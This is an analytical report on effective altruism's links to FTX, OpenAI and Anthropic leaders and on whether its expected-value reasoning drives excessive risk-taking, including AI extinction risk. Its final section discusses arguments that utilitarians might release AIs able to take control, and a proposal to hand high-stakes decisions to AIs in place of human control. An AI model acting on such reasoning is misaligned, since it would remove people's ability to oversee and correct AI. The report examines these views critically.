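# Effective altruism's influence on technology company leadership and its national security implications

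## What effective altruism is and who in technology companies is tied to it

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good with given resources. It developed among Oxford philosophers and American charity analysts in the late 2000s and first focused on choosing charities. People connected to the movement have since founded, funded, governed or staffed several large technology companies. The best known are FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier AI companies (developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models).

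That reach has become a political question in the United States. Critics argue that EA thinking makes executives take dangerous risks or sets them against their own government. In September 2026, senior defense officials began attacking the movement by name. Defenders reply that leaders with these ties are more careful than the people who would replace them. A few of the people relevant to this report are clearly members of the movement, but most are linked to it through a past job, a grant, a pledge or a marriage. Both sides often talk about "the effective altruists" at a company without making this distinction.

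### Origins and method

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. The moral argument goes back to a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Peter Singer wrote that a stranger's distance from us makes no difference to our duty to help. In the United States, two young hedge fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had started GiveWell in 2007 to work out what charities achieve per dollar. The name came in 2011, when Giving What We Can and a careers nonprofit, 80,000 Hours, voted to call their joint umbrella organization the Centre for Effective Altruism.

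Effective altruists start from the moral principle of impartiality, which holds that everyone's well-being counts equally, wherever they live. Many extend this to animals, and some to people who do not exist yet. Impartiality leads them to compare causes before choosing one, whereas most charities start with a cause, such as education, and look for good ways to serve it. Effective altruists ask how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how far extra money would go toward solving it, and how much attention it already gets. The last criterion favors obscure problems, because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually does more than the hundredth million.

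Effective altruists rely on expected value to compare options. They multiply each possible result by its probability, then add up the products. In 2010, for example, Dario Amodei, then a physics graduate student at Princeton and now Anthropic's chief executive, explained in a post on GiveWell's blog, *My donation for 2009*, how he had decided where to give $10,000. He compared two charities. VillageReach improved the delivery of childhood vaccines, and GiveWell put its cost at about $545 per infant death averted. Stop TB gave governments money for tuberculosis treatment, at somewhere between $150 and $750 per death averted, mostly among adults.

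If everything goes to plan, $10,000 averts about 18 deaths through VillageReach. At $450, the middle of GiveWell's range, it averts about 22 through Stop TB. Now suppose that VillageReach has a 90% chance of working as planned and Stop TB a 50% chance, and that a failed program achieves nothing. (These two probabilities are invented for the illustration.)

- VillageReach: 0.9 × 18 ≈ 16 deaths averted
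- Stop TB: 0.5 × 22 = 11 deaths averted

VillageReach comes out ahead, but Amodei also thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. If it is counted as twice as bad, Stop TB leads by 22 to 16. The ranking therefore depends on probabilities and values, neither of which can be looked up in a table. In the comments, Ord disputed the values, arguing that a child who survives lives the same adult years as well as the adolescent ones.

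Amodei gave most weight to what he called execution, and preferred a charity with a short chain of steps in which few things could go wrong. Cost-effectiveness favored Stop TB, execution favored VillageReach, and he thought the two nearly level. He chose VillageReach, partly to reward a small charity for careful work. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, retells the episode critically, dwells on the ratio between adults and infants, and finds it "unbecoming" to put numbers on human lives. Amodei's reasoning did include the ratio, but it favored Stop TB, the charity he turned down.

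The post also helps to distinguish the use of expected value from risk neutrality, which means ranking choices by expected value alone, with no extra weight on avoiding ruin. If a third charity had one chance in a thousand of saving 20,000 people and otherwise no effect, a risk-neutral donor would choose it over VillageReach, because its expected value is 20 lives rather than 16, even though the money would almost certainly achieve nothing. Amodei instead preferred short, checkable chains, at least in 2010 and with $10,000 at stake. The movement's basic definition does not require risk neutrality, and MacAskill has since endorsed a version of effective altruism in which people do the most good they can "without violating constraints". Some of the movement's large funders have nonetheless made long shots part of their method.

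### Why part of the movement turned to AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. It comes from applying impartiality across time as well as distance. Combined with expected-value reasoning, it gives enormous weight to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. If 10 billion people live in each of the next thousand centuries, or 10 trillion in all, then an action that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 million lives in expectation, more than any bed-net program could save. The weak point is the one-in-a-million estimate, because no trial can measure it and a donor who is wrong by a factor of a thousand has no way to find out.

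A person can worry about AI without any of this. If advanced AI might kill a large share of the people alive today, ordinary concern for the living is enough. What the movement supplied was the habit of looking for large, neglected problems, and in the 2010s very few people worked on the safety of AI. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the field of AI safety probably would not exist in its current form had effective altruists not rated it highly on those tests. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grantmaker in this area, as the outlet discloses.)

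Much of the reasoning came from that same grantmaker when it was called Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By the time it was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it had directed more than $4 billion in grants to causes from malaria to farm animal welfare. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the research team that Carlsmith joined there in 2019 and later led. Colleagues summed up the hypotheses under study as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", meaning that transformative systems might arrive within decades, improve quickly, reshape the economy and prove catastrophic. The team wanted to do for AI what GiveWell had done for bed nets, publishing its reasoning in enough detail for a distrustful reader to check. But GiveWell could draw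 on measured vaccination and death rates, while the AI reports had to estimate quantities such as the computing power equivalent to a human brain.

Many effective altruists who worry about AI have gone to work at the companies building it. Forlini finds them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and says they are drawn there by the beliefs that AI could do humanity great good and that someone must find ways to keep it under human control.

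AI is only one part of the movement. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) counts tens of thousands of participants, who have given $1.4 billion through evaluators such as GiveWell to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. Singer helped launch the movement and is defending it, but the figures are GiveWell's published estimates. Olvera (2026), a participant and former diplomat, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. So even an executive who is a confirmed effective altruist might hold almost any view on how dangerous AI is.

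### Degrees of connection

In this report, an EA tie is a documented link between a person or company and the movement. These links differ greatly in their value as evidence. Self-identification is the best guide to what a person believes. Past employment at an EA organization suggests sympathy with the movement, at least at the time. Funding may give the funder influence over the recipient, but it is weak evidence of the recipient's views. A board or trustee seat carries formal power regardless of what its holder believes. A family link gives access but doesn't prove belief or power.

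| Person | Position in technology | Tie to the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Founder of FTX; early investor in Anthropic | Self-identified; major funder until FTX failed |
| Ben Mann | Co-founder of Anthropic | Self-identified, in a 2019 blog post |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Co-founder of Facebook and Asana; early investor in Anthropic | Funder; the largest behind Open Philanthropy |
| Jaan Tallinn | Founding engineer of Skype; early investor in Anthropic | Funder of some EA causes |
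| Holden Karnofsky | OpenAI director, 2017–2021; at Anthropic since January 2025 | Co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy |
| Joe Carlsmith | At Anthropic since November 2025 | Past employment at Open Philanthropy |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Pledge, advisory role and family link; rejects the label |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic | Family link; rejects the label |

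Bankman-Fried is the clearest case of a chief executive who publicly embraced the movement, and his fraud conviction is a large part of why others now avoid its name. Moskovitz and Tallinn put money into both the movement and Anthropic, but neither runs a frontier AI company. Their investments show that two people who cared about AI risk trusted Anthropic's founders in its early days, but not whether they had any say over the company afterward.

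### Karnofsky and the OpenAI grant

A 2017 grant gave an EA organization formal power inside an AI company. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, says that Open Philanthropy "reportedly" gave OpenAI $30 million that year. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which Open Philanthropy published that March, confirms the grant and sets it at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy received no equity, but its executive director, Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

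Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended less on the money than on the partnership, and above all on the chance to shape how OpenAI handled safety. It wanted to be close to the few industry groups that aimed at transformative AI, did leading research and employed top talent, and it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best fit. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was likely to be extraordinarily important, far more so than any organization that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy also described itself as willing to spend heavily "for a relatively small chance of very large impact". The grant applied this expected-value reasoning, with its high tolerance for failure, to the governance of a technology company.

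The terms of the grant do not support some retellings that make OpenAI sound like a creation of the movement. OpenAI had existed since 2015 and had other large sources of money. It approached Open Philanthropy first, about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret, and it expected that the two might disagree again.

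The same write-up has the best early evidence of how close the people involved were. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked for the company that was about to receive the money. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this at the time, which is to its credit but does not remove the conflict of interest.

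Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped start Anthropic. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic as a member of its technical staff, a hire that the company confirmed to Fortune (2025) but had not announced. Transformer reports that he went on to lead the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the published policy that links the development of more capable models to safety measures. He has the most substantial ties of anyone in the table, having co-founded two of the movement's main institutions and sat on OpenAI's board. He now shapes safety policy at Anthropic and is married to its president.

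### What the Amodeis have said

Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Dario told a *New York Times* podcast in 2023 that he did not consider himself one, but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Shultz cites both remarks but does not believe them, pointing to Daniela and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website, where the couple said they were "both excited about effective altruism".

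Skeptics can also cite other ties. Dario found GiveWell in 2008, gave through it, wrote for its blog and advised Open Philanthropy. He has also signed the Giving What We Can pledge, as have Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, and Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to MacAskill, according to Transformer. The pledge is hard to classify because it is a public commitment to one of the movement's founding institutions, but a person can promise a tenth of their income to good charities without accepting longtermism or the movement's other ideas. Similarly, all seven Anthropic co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but this does not bind them to EA causes.

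Daniela's *Wired* answer is hard to reconcile with her wedding website and her marriage to a co-founder of GiveWell. In a later interview she compared her position to overlapping with a political ideology without joining the party, which fits the record much better, as does her brother's "very sympathetic". Shultz makes a stronger charge about Anthropic employees generally, that some are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". This may be true of some of them. But a person who drops a label after a scandal may have changed their mind, may never have fully agreed with it, or may be protecting a company's reputation, and we cannot tell which from the public statements.

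The effective altruist label may matter less than it seems for understanding how the Amodeis run Anthropic. Nobody disputes that they share the movement's concern with catastrophic risk from AI. It is uncertain whether they also share its more contested habits, such as ranking actions by expected value or giving great weight to the far future, and a 16-year-old blog post about vaccines is weak evidence on that question.

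### Directors, staff and the survey

Helen Toner, an outside director on OpenAI's board when it briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, had EA ties through her earlier work at Open Philanthropy. Inside Philanthropy describes Adam D'Angelo, another outside director at the time, as the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former chief technology officer of Facebook. Neither job is a tie to the movement. D'Angelo is the only one of the 2023 outside directors who still holds a seat. Loose claims about whole companies are common, including one that all of these directors had EA ties.

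Tangermann (2026) writes in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that Anthropic "was born out of the effective altruist movement". Seven OpenAI employees left to found the company in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the seven left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were neither serious enough about safety nor trustworthy enough to control the technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many of those had a background in effective altruism.

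How much of that remains is hard to measure, since Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. The nearest thing to a count is Transformer's report that nearly 30 of them, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group, but well under 1% of Anthropic's workforce. Conference registrations surely undercount sympathizers, perhaps badly. They also don't show how senior the registrants are. Similarly, the reports of effective altruists at Google DeepMind are about people who work there, not the executives who run it.

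Anthropic's founders and employees are also becoming a potential source of money for the movement. When investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in early 2026, Transformer put the co-founders' combined pledge at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might one day review the company's safety claims. EA funders used their money to gain a board seat in 2017, but EA organizations could eventually depend on an AI company's shareholders for funding.

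Journalists often describe the movement through its community survey. According to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, roughly 1,850 people answered the 2024 edition. Forlini reports that respondents are 68.8% men, 75% white, and about 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32.4. The median age has risen from 25 in 2014 to 31. Respondents consider themselves part of the community and chose to take the survey, and they are a small fraction of the tens of thousands whom Singer counts. A handful of executives among them would barely affect the averages, and sympathizers who refuse the label, as the Amodeis do, may well not respond. The movement's overall political leaning also can't be used to infer a particular chief executive's politics, let alone how much risk that person will accept.

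Effective altruism's documented reach among the leaders of these companies is fairly narrow. Bankman-Fried ran FTX. Karnofsky held an OpenAI board seat for four years, and Toner was on the board in 2023. At Anthropic, co-founder Mann has identified himself as an effective altruist, and two other co-founders took the pledge. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors, have included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other usual claims are inferences: that the Amodeis privately hold the full doctrine, that the sympathies of early staff still set company policy, or that someone's philosophy explains any particular decision. Some of these are plausible, perhaps the second most of all, but the ties alone cannot establish them.

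## The case that effective altruist thinking makes executives take excessive risks

Critics who blame effective altruism for dangerous risk-taking must explain why its ideas, beyond any personal ties, would lead an executive to accept a gamble that other executives would refuse. The reason is that effective altruists can apply the expected-value reasoning they use on charities to the question of how to earn the money they give. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, explained this reasoning at length in two interviews in early 2022, before the exchange collapsed that November.

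### From impartial giving to risk neutrality

An ordinary founder has good reason not to bet everything. The first $10 million changes a person's life and the next $10 million changes it much less, so losing a fortune hurts more than doubling it helps. Someone who plans to give the money away is in a different position, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The altruist wants to do as much good as possible, and the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first.
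2. The world's problems are so large that one donor barely dents them, so twice the money does about twice the good.
3. The altruist should therefore be close to risk-neutral about money, ranking gambles by their average payoff alone.
4. So the altruist should accept some bets that an ordinary founder would be right to refuse.

Bankman-Fried defended the first two steps in an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), the movement's careers nonprofit. "More good is more good", he said. Fighting a single tropical disease could absorb a billion dollars a year, and he guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion overall before they risked running out of good uses for it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, supplied the conclusion himself. Staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be "madness" for an individual, he said, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried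 completely agreed. (80,000 Hours has since added a notice to the page withdrawing its endorsement of him.)

He had reasoned this way when he started FTX in 2019. He already ran a successful trading firm, Alameda Research, and he gave a new exchange a 20% chance of succeeding at all, which made him the most optimistic person at the company. But the biggest exchanges made a few billion dollars a year, and a fifth of that is about $400 million. He discounted the figure further because a successful FTX would probably not become the biggest exchange, and he still thought the venture might be worth a billion dollars in expectation. The bet was defensible, and many founders with no connection to effective altruism accept similar odds. If FTX had failed to attract users, its founders would have lost some time and capital, and Alameda would have carried on.

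The reasoning works best when many altruists make separate bets. Suppose 100 founders each have a 20% chance of earning $1 billion for charity and otherwise earn nothing. On average they would raise $20 billion in total, and if their fortunes are independent, the total would fall between $12 billion and $28 billion about 95% of the time. The charities would face little risk even though about four in five founders would fail. If all 100 had instead chosen safe careers worth $100 million each, the charities would have received half as much. Some critics dislike even this version. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* cites Vipul Naik, who thinks the movement pushes young people too hard toward risks such as starting companies.

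Donors' risks don't average out when one donor holds a large share of the total funding. According to 80,000 Hours, Bankman-Fried was the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects by 2022, so other donors' gains would not make up for the loss of his fortune.

### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried had gone further in January 2022, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, asked whether a "Benthamite", someone who like the philosopher Jeremy Bentham judges actions by the total happiness they produce, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that the answer was yes. This is a bolder claim than risk neutrality about money because it covers gambles with people's lives.

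Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said that the second Earth would have to be in a separate universe, since people might otherwise have settled it anyway, and that a real player could hardly know the offer was genuine. With those caveats set aside, he accepted the hypothetical. Cowen objected that repeated play would surely end in nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence".

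The same game is easier to follow with money. A player stakes everything on an even-money bet, wins with probability 0.51, and then stakes everything again. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds:

- expected wealth is 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times the original stake
- the chance of having anything left is 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%

Both figures are correct because roughly one player in 840 wins all ten rounds and ends up with 1,024 times the stake. The others have nothing, so the average is 1.22 times the stake. A risk-neutral player who gets this far should keep playing, since every extra round raises the expected value by another 2%. The same reasoning applies after every win, so a player who follows it for long enough is practically certain to lose everything.

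Professional gamblers often use a different rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. Under the Kelly rule, a gambler bets the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet won with probability *p*, that fraction is 2*p* − 1, or 2% here, where *p* is 0.51.

| After ten rounds | Staking everything | Staking 2% of wealth each round |
|---|---|---|
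| Expected wealth (start = 1) | 1.22 | 1.004 |
| Best case | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.82 |
| Chance of ruin | 99.88% | 0% |

The Kelly bettor can never lose everything, but with an edge this small, typical wealth takes about 3,500 rounds to double.

The rule assumes that the bettor faces the same kind of bet many times, reinvests the winnings, and can divide the stake as finely as needed. Founders often can't divide their stake this way, because they can't start 2% of a company. The rule also assumes known odds. If the true probability of winning is 0.49 rather than 0.51, the right stake is zero, and the player who stakes everything for ten rounds has an expected wealth of 0.82 instead of 1.22. An error of two percentage points is small for a business forecast. In the April interview, seven months before FTX went bankrupt, Bankman-Fried put the chance that he would end up giving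 away less than $1 billion at under 10%.

None of this refutes risk neutrality. The Kelly rule is equivalent to maximizing the average logarithm of wealth, which makes going from $1 billion to $2 billion worth as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. A person who values every dollar equally will reject that assumption and point out that staking everything gives higher average wealth after any number of rounds. The table shows only how strange the consequences are. Constantin also sees the problem as a choice of which premise to give up, the linear value of money or formal models of decision-making altogether. She wants to reject the coin-flipping but keep calculated risks, probabilities and big ambitions.

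### Replies to the argument

The second step is the easiest to attack, because returns to giving diminish. Bankman-Fried partly conceded this to Cowen. He agreed it was "sort of true" that the movement now lacked people and projects more than money, though he could still see billions of dollars a year being well spent. Even a slight decline in returns rules out bets with the slimmest edge. Staking everything on a 51% chance of doubling it makes sense only if twice the money does at least 1 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.96 times as much good. An altruist with $10 billion should therefore refuse the bet if a second $10 billion would do even 5% less good than the first.

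Diminishing returns rule out little else, though, so this reply limits the argument without defeating it. Suppose each dollar does equal good up to Bankman-Fried's $100 billion and none beyond it. An altruist with $10 billion should then play three rounds to try to reach $80 billion, accepting an 87% chance of ruin for a 6% gain in expected good. Bets with a bigger edge are even harder to rule out. For example, a one-in-five chance of multiplying the money by ten is worth taking unless ten times the money does less than five times the good.

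Harm to third parties further limits how much risk this reasoning can justify. Wiblin's imaginary gambler loses only his own $10 billion, but a failing financial company also loses its customers' savings. A double-or-nothing bet of $10 billion with a 51% chance of winning gains just $200 million on average, so a loss that also did about $410 million of harm to other people would cancel the gain. An expected-value calculation that included this harm would therefore reject many gambles that look attractive when only the founder's money is counted. It would still approve some very large ones, and a founder who does the calculation himself may undercount the harm to others.

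A side constraint is a rule against certain acts, such as using customers' deposits without permission, even when they would have good results on average. Under such a rule, the argument fails completely for any bet that depends on fraud. A person can be risk-neutral with their own money and never stake anyone else's. MacAskill's later, constrained version of effective altruism allows this, and it would have permitted the launch of FTX. But pure utilitarianism has no side constraints, and Bankman-Fried agreed when Cowen described him as "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian".

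Two months before FTX failed, Karnofsky (2022) warned effective altruists about the dangers of maximizing in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which he considered a terrible idea for anyone not really sure they had picked the right thing. Effective altruists are trying to maximize the good, but they disagree about what it is and cannot reliably define or measure it. Karnofsky thought it was unclear at best whether utilitarianism tells people to keep their promises when breaking them would free them to do more good, or to be honest when honesty costs donations. Even if 80% of the movement's utilitarians chose honesty, he wrote, the other 20% would be enough to make the community unusually dishonest.

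One objection is that a competent maximizer would be honest, because people who can't be trusted don't achieve much. Karnofsky suspected this was true but doubted that the case for it was strong enough to persuade everyone. He also pointed out that spreading a goal can harm it if some of the people who adopt it pursue it ruthlessly. At the time he was fairly reassuring about the movement, because he thought most effective altruists were moderate people who mixed its ideas with ordinary decency. After FTX collapsed, he said he would write that part quite differently. He also disclosed that he had been growing less cautious at Open Philanthropy before the collapse, partly because people around FTX seemed to be doing well without caution. This lends some support to the critics' suspicion that an appetite for risk can spread through the movement.

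One commenter on the essay argued, contrary to Karnofsky, that the pressures on effective altruists push them toward moderation, because they want to be liked, were raised on common-sense morality and worry about embarrassing one another. The commenter added that moral uncertainty also favors moderation. Someone who is 70% confident in utilitarianism and gives the other 30% to a theory that forbids gambling with people's lives should not act as if utilitarianism were certain. This restrains people less the more confident they are in utilitarianism, and it barely restrains a true believer. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written critical notes on the movement, says effective altruism comes in different "strengths", depending on how fully a person accepts the instruction to maximize. The argument about excessive risk applies mainly to the strongest version.

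The most direct challenge is to the third step. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give bad outcomes extra weight, beyond how bad they are. In her theory, a gamble that produces an amount of good *G* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, is worth *r*(*p*) × *G*, where the function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person has *r*(*p*) = *p*. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², and would value the first round of the double-or-nothing game at 0.51² × 2 ≈ 0.52 of the original stake, so they would refuse to play even if every dollar did the same amount of good.

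If Buchak is right, an altruist can accept the first two steps and reject the third, so the argument does not prove that altruists must gamble. Gambling may still be rational, because her theory lets people choose their attitude to risk within limits. Many decision theorists reject the theory because it breaks the standard rule that the ranking of two gambles should not depend on outcomes they have in common.

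Risk aversion keeps a donor out of the double-or-nothing game, but it does not automatically favor human survival. In a 2022 paper on effective altruism and human extinction, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew applied risk-averse decision theory to longtermism. He found that, under longtermists' own assumptions about value, the theory sometimes recommends hastening extinction. The far future might contain enormous suffering as well as enormous happiness, and a person who gives extra weight to the worst cases may find that gamble unattractive.

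### Financial, legal and catastrophic risk

The argument so far is mostly about financial risk, but executives also take legal risks, by accepting some chance of breaking the law, and catastrophic risks, by accepting some chance of mass death. A leader's willingness to take one kind of risk doesn't reliably predict their willingness to take the others. For example, a founder might risk the company's survival every year but never mislead an auditor.

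Bankman-Fried spoke freely about financial risk. His answer about the two Earths concerned catastrophic risk, but only as a thought experiment. He sounded careful about legal risk, telling 80,000 Hours that he spent more than half his time on regulation and went to Washington every couple of weeks. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers, as Confino (2024) recalls in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*. Risk neutrality doesn't require fraud, but a person with no side constraints weighs prison and customers' losses against the expected gain, and a large enough gain can outweigh them. Cowen returned to the two Earths exchange in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), published in March, the month of the sentencing.

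Expected-value reasoning, however, usually favors caution about catastrophic risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Counting future generations, as longtermists do, raises the expected toll to 10 billion on a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people. A risk-neutral longtermist could therefore bet a company on a 51% chance yet refuse to release such a model. Häggström is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers, and thinks the lives of people alive today are reason enough for caution.

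The same reasoning can justify taking the risk if holding back also looks dangerous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were no higher than 2%, a threshold he calls his "Faust parameter". He argues that humanity faces plenty of other threats and that AI might save us from them. Competition has a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive believes rival companies will build advanced AI anyway, with a 20% chance of extinction, and that a more careful company could cut this to 19% by joining the race. An executive who minimizes expected deaths will join because of a one-point difference that nobody can measure, and so help to build a technology with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

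Häggström makes two objections that do not depend on exact estimates. The first is that risks accumulate. If each new model is allowed to carry a 2% chance of extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. This is the double-or-nothing game with better odds per round. The second is that AI companies have asked almost nobody for consent, whereas a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes at least asks the passengers. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would halt most large projects, so he argues for consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

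People at the leading companies give odds far above Aaronson's 2%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and has said that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He was speaking publicly in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives".

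Believing that the danger is high is different from being willing to accept it, and a company that kept its estimate private would be no safer. The companies show their willingness to accept the danger by continuing to build. Amodei's 25% includes bad outcomes short of extinction, so comparing it directly with Aaronson's 2% would be unfair, but Hubinger's figure is for extinction and is at least five times Aaronson's.

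It is harder to show that effective altruism is responsible. Elon Musk, whose xAI also builds frontier models, has put the risk as high as 20%. Häggström offers four explanations, which he admits are speculative, for why lab leaders carry on: they think someone else will build it if they don't, they want their own company to get there first for humanity's sake, they are overconfident about solving the safety problem, and they respond to market incentives. He finds the second motive in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The willingness to run such risks also predates effective altruism. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely but could not quite rule it out, and the project went ahead.

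### Hendrycks on utilitarians and sentient AIs

Most critics who say effective altruism encourages excessive risk-taking think that effective altruists might cause a catastrophe while trying to prevent one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, argues instead that some of them might accept human extinction as a worthwhile sacrifice, in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 9, 2026).

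Hendrycks criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being across all sentient beings. If AIs can be sentient, their well-being counts too. They might also turn electricity into happiness far more efficiently than people turn food into it, and exist in far greater numbers, in which case a total utilitarian should direct resources to them. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed such "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Hendrycks takes this as evidence of what utilitarians prioritize, even though the compromise keeps humans alive.

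He concedes that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies would endorse human extinction. His argument depends on only two further claims. The first is that nobody can control the outcome precisely, and the second is that people may have to choose between making human survival more likely and keeping open the possibility of a vast, happy AI civilization. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of society and limit the power of AIs, utilitarians who saw this as locking in a much worse future might be tempted to release AIs that could take control, and accept some chance that humanity would not survive.

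The argument relies heavily on risk neutrality, although Hendrycks doesn't use the term. If a future full of blissful AIs would be 1,000 times as good as a human one, then a 1% chance of getting it has ten times the expected value of certain human survival. The replies to Bankman-Fried's argument therefore also apply here. A utilitarian has reason to refuse the bet if they are risk-averse, give real weight to other moral theories, or accept a constraint against gambling with other people's lives.

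The evidence about actual people is thin. To show influence at the companies, the AI Frontiers essay relies mostly on the Amodeis' personal ties to Karnofsky and Amanda Askell's to MacAskill. It also claims that effective altruists hold the main alignment posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of this shows what anyone believes about replacing humanity. The people Hendrycks quotes as openly relaxed about that prospect mostly belong to a rival camp, the accelerationists, who value intelligence and growth over well-being. They include the computer scientist Rich Sutton and, reportedly, the former Google chief executive Larry Page. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price about AI figures with similar attitudes, whom Price calls the "cheerful apocalyptics".

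Matthew Adelstein, Hendrycks's best example of a utilitarian, works outside the AI companies. Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argued in a guest post for the think tank Forethought that we should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral philosophy and can change their values as a result. He thinks this would be much better than retaining human control. In a comment on the Forethought site that appears to be his, he adds that some handovers "might be really bad" and that he supports only those to smart, reflective and virtuous AIs. His position is close to the one that Hendrycks fears.

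The essay's only numbers come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch estimates that roughly one in ten AI professionals would not mind humanity dying out because they think AI will be morally better than people, and that one in twenty accepts it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks uses the comparison to argue that utilitarians are the bigger threat. But these estimates are one person's impressions, not survey results. In 2024, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch thought that between 1% and 10% of AI developers would accept extinction in the service of other goals. That range covered every motive, from misanthropy to romantic attachment to AIs. A person can also think AI is morally superior without being a utilitarian or having any connection to effective altruism, and the figures describe people who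 work in AI generally, not executives.

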